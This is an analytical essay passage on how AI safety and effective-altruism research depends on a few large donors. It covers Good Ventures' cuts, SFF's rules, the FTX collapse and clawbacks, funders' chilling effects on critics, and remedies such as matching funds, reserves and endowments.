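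An applicant who doesn't suit Good Ventures may face other restrictions at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka, who was planning a rival platform, said that about 25 advocacy groups had expected quick "speculation grants" before SFF decided to hold the grants back. He guessed that the delay affected $3 million to $10 million. He also complained that SFF permanently bans funding for anyone who appears to advocate violence, a rule he said covered even jokes by fictional characters. A vague rule with a permanent penalty could make applicants avoid much more than it is meant to prevent, although a funder has good reason to avoid groups that might encourage violence.

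### Fear of offending funders

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk*, a paper arguing that existential-risk studies lacked a rigorous and safe method. In a post with the same title, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, partly in arguments over whether effective altruist funders would turn against them and their institutions. Colleagues had warned them that funders might do so, but they did not know whether the warnings were justified.

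In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had come to think much of the field's methodology "made no sense". She described a field that effective altruists funded, staffed and led. On this view, critics needed the approval of people who shared the assumptions they were criticizing.

The account is good evidence that some people in the field were afraid. Even mistaken fear can suppress research, because a young academic who expects to lose a grant may drop a paper without asking the funder. But the account can't show that a funder would have punished the authors, and they reported no threat from one. Some colleagues may also have opposed publication because they thought the paper was wrong.

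One case cannot show how common the problem is. Cremer and Kemp published despite pressure, but papers that people abandoned out of fear leave no public record. An anonymous survey of researchers would help. So would comparing how funders treated critics and non-critics with similar records, but that would require access to rejected applications.

Cremer called for bottom-up control over how funding is distributed, more transparent decisions, protection for whistleblowers and money for critical work. Some readers objected that making everything democratic would create a lot of bureaucracy. She answered that nobody was proposing to do that, and that the question was which procedures lead to the best judgements. The FTX Future Fund later paid for a contest for criticism of effective altruism. This showed that at least one big funder was willing to reward some criticism, but a prize does little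 to reassure someone whose salary depends on a grant being renewed.

Moskovitz accepted in 2024 that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. He was relying on Habryka's impression of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, so his admission may not be stronger evidence than a grantee's complaint. In the same discussion, Habryka told him that the combined grants of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were bad for the world. Habryka had already lost their support, so his frankness is little evidence of how free current grantees feel to speak.

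Public criticism made Moskovitz more guarded. He declined to explain particular cuts because every detail gave people something else to attack, and he once said it had been a mistake to speak up at all. Grantees had to guess what he would object to, which probably made them more cautious than a clear list of exclusions would have.

### Announced exits and sudden collapse

The table compares three donors' departures. The Good Ventures estimate is based on Open Philanthropy's annual giving of about $750 million in early 2024. Much of the money included in the estimate probably went to animal welfare.

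| | MacArthur Foundation | Good Ventures, 2024 cuts | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nearly three years | Told affected grantees before the public; period unknown | None |
| Money lost | About $15 million a year | Up to about $38 million a year | About $90 million in unpaid promises |
| Grants already paid | Grantees kept them | Grantees kept them | FTX's estate recovered about $70 million from charities of all kinds |
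| What followed | $30 million in final grants; a smaller consortium in 2025 | Partial reopening in October 2025 | Emergency grants from other funders |

A charity loses future income when a funder announces its exit, but when a donor collapses because of fraud, the charity may also have to repay money it has already spent. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15 per cent of it on lawyers, so it kept about $350,000 of every $1 million. If it had already spent the full million, it would have needed about $650,000 from other funders.

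The field's other donors bore much of that burden. Tallinn and an associated organisation provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement, most of it as an advance on future gifts. He now expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. Buterin and McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023 to help keep Lightcone running. FTX's failure therefore used up money that might have supported other projects, and it will reduce Lightcone's income for years.

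Advance notice of a funder's exit clearly helps grantees, but about half of MacArthur's core grantees had still found no replacement for its money by the time it left. The arms-control groups that coped had relied on MacArthur for only about a quarter of their income, whereas Lightcone lost two of its three main funders. There are too few cases to separate the effect of notice from the effect of depending less on the donor to begin with.

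Berger apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" of the 2024 cuts. One reader argued that a funder should give more notice when it leaves a whole subject than when it drops a single group, because all its former grantees will then compete for the same few donors. That seems right, especially for a funder that has supplied most of a subject's money.

### What a few donors made possible

The first argument for dependence on a few funders is that some work might not have been funded without them. Thiel and Tallinn could back MIRI when GiveWell would not, because they had to convince only themselves. Other donors were patient, as Carnegie was in funding contacts between American and Soviet experts.

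Coefficient Giving points to several early grants that later proved valuable. It supported Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking abilities by Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and LAB-Bench, which developers use to check for biological risks before releasing a model. It also paid think tanks to study how to build safeguards into AI chips and prevent model theft. It funded Theorem, now a company that makes tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, when it was a research nonprofit. Coefficient chose these examples for an appeal to new donors, so they show that some grants succeeded but not how many failed.

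Most of these advantages come from letting someone act on their own judgement, so a field with ten independent donors could have them as easily as a field with one, and might have more of them. When Open Philanthropy was slow to fund technical safety, the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of it.

Some benefits depend on a funder's size. Few donors could have promised $160 million to a new alignment organisation, and a group with one large grant can spend more time on research and less on fundraising. A dominant funder can also refuse to support projects that might embarrass everyone else. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that FTX had spent heavily on things that looked bad and had damaged Open Philanthropy's reputation too. The participant favoured having more funders but doubted that the movement could have both more funders and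 better publicity. Moskovitz wanted more funders partly so that others would share the blame, though he admitted that FTX's presence had not protected him from it.

### Which remedies have worked?

Nearly everyone in that discussion wanted more donors, and Berger called the reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had made the problem worse. It had declined to fund his work on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract new donors, and he felt its staff had discouraged him from building SFF's system. Another participant replied that it was natural for Tallinn to pay for tools that helped distribute his own money. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged such work, and accepted much of the responsibility for the time lost.

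Many grantees limit the share of their income that comes from Good Ventures. These limits can protect an individual group, but they can't work for the whole field without much more money from other funders. In the fullest count for 2025, Coefficient committed $416 million to AI safety and biosecurity, and all other funders gave $170 million. If no grantee took more than half its income from Coefficient, Coefficient could give at most $170 million, even if all the other funders' money went to groups it also supports. The field would lose the remaining $246 million, or 42 per cent of its funding.

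Matching offers have brought in some new donors. About 350 people gave to MIRI during its matched fundraiser in December 2025. More than half were new donors, who gave 38 per cent of the money, or roughly $685,000 before matching. MIRI received 71 per cent of the donations on or after 25 December, which suggests the deadline helped, but many Americans give at the end of the year for tax reasons anyway.

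Independent advisers can correct one funder's mistakes, as the Tactical Opportunities Fund did, but they are less independent if they worry about offending the biggest donor. Habryka thought that a new donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would always consider Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz answered that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave the board. By that reasoning, a second large donor would make the staff freer, but that donor would have to trust the staff before they had gained that freedom.

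The S-Process could reduce the need for trust, because a donor can see which grants another $1 million would pay for before deciding whether to give it. Habryka told Chen that this should attract people who are reluctant to hand a fortune to a foundation's staff. The process also lets a donor who planned to give $2 million cut the sum to $200,000 at the last moment, which makes applicants' income less certain.

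Public money has worked best after privately funded researchers have shown what to do. Congress took up foundation-funded researchers' ideas for securing Soviet weapons, and the UK AI Security Institute now works on AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered with Open Philanthropy's support. Governments can pay for such work on a scale that few philanthropists can match. But they have little reason to fund critics of their own policies, and their priorities can change after an election.

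A large donor could also endow an independent grantmaker and give up control over its choices. Moskovitz once suggested this, but his staff told him it was naive to think critics would stop blaming him for the grants. Many San Francisco residents had already come to see him and Tuna as backers of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group they funded in 2019 for unrelated work later supported Boudin. An endowment would still make the recipients more secure, and Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if finding other large donors proved impossible.

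Reserves have the best record of protecting individual institutes, including MIRI during its change of strategy and the Global Challenges Foundation after its founder's death. But money held in reserve isn't funding research, which matters a great deal if the most dangerous period for AI is only a few years away. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled in 2026, mostly because of a gift from Moskovitz. The gift did not make the field's funding less concentrated, but MIRI could now keep working for several years if it lost his support.
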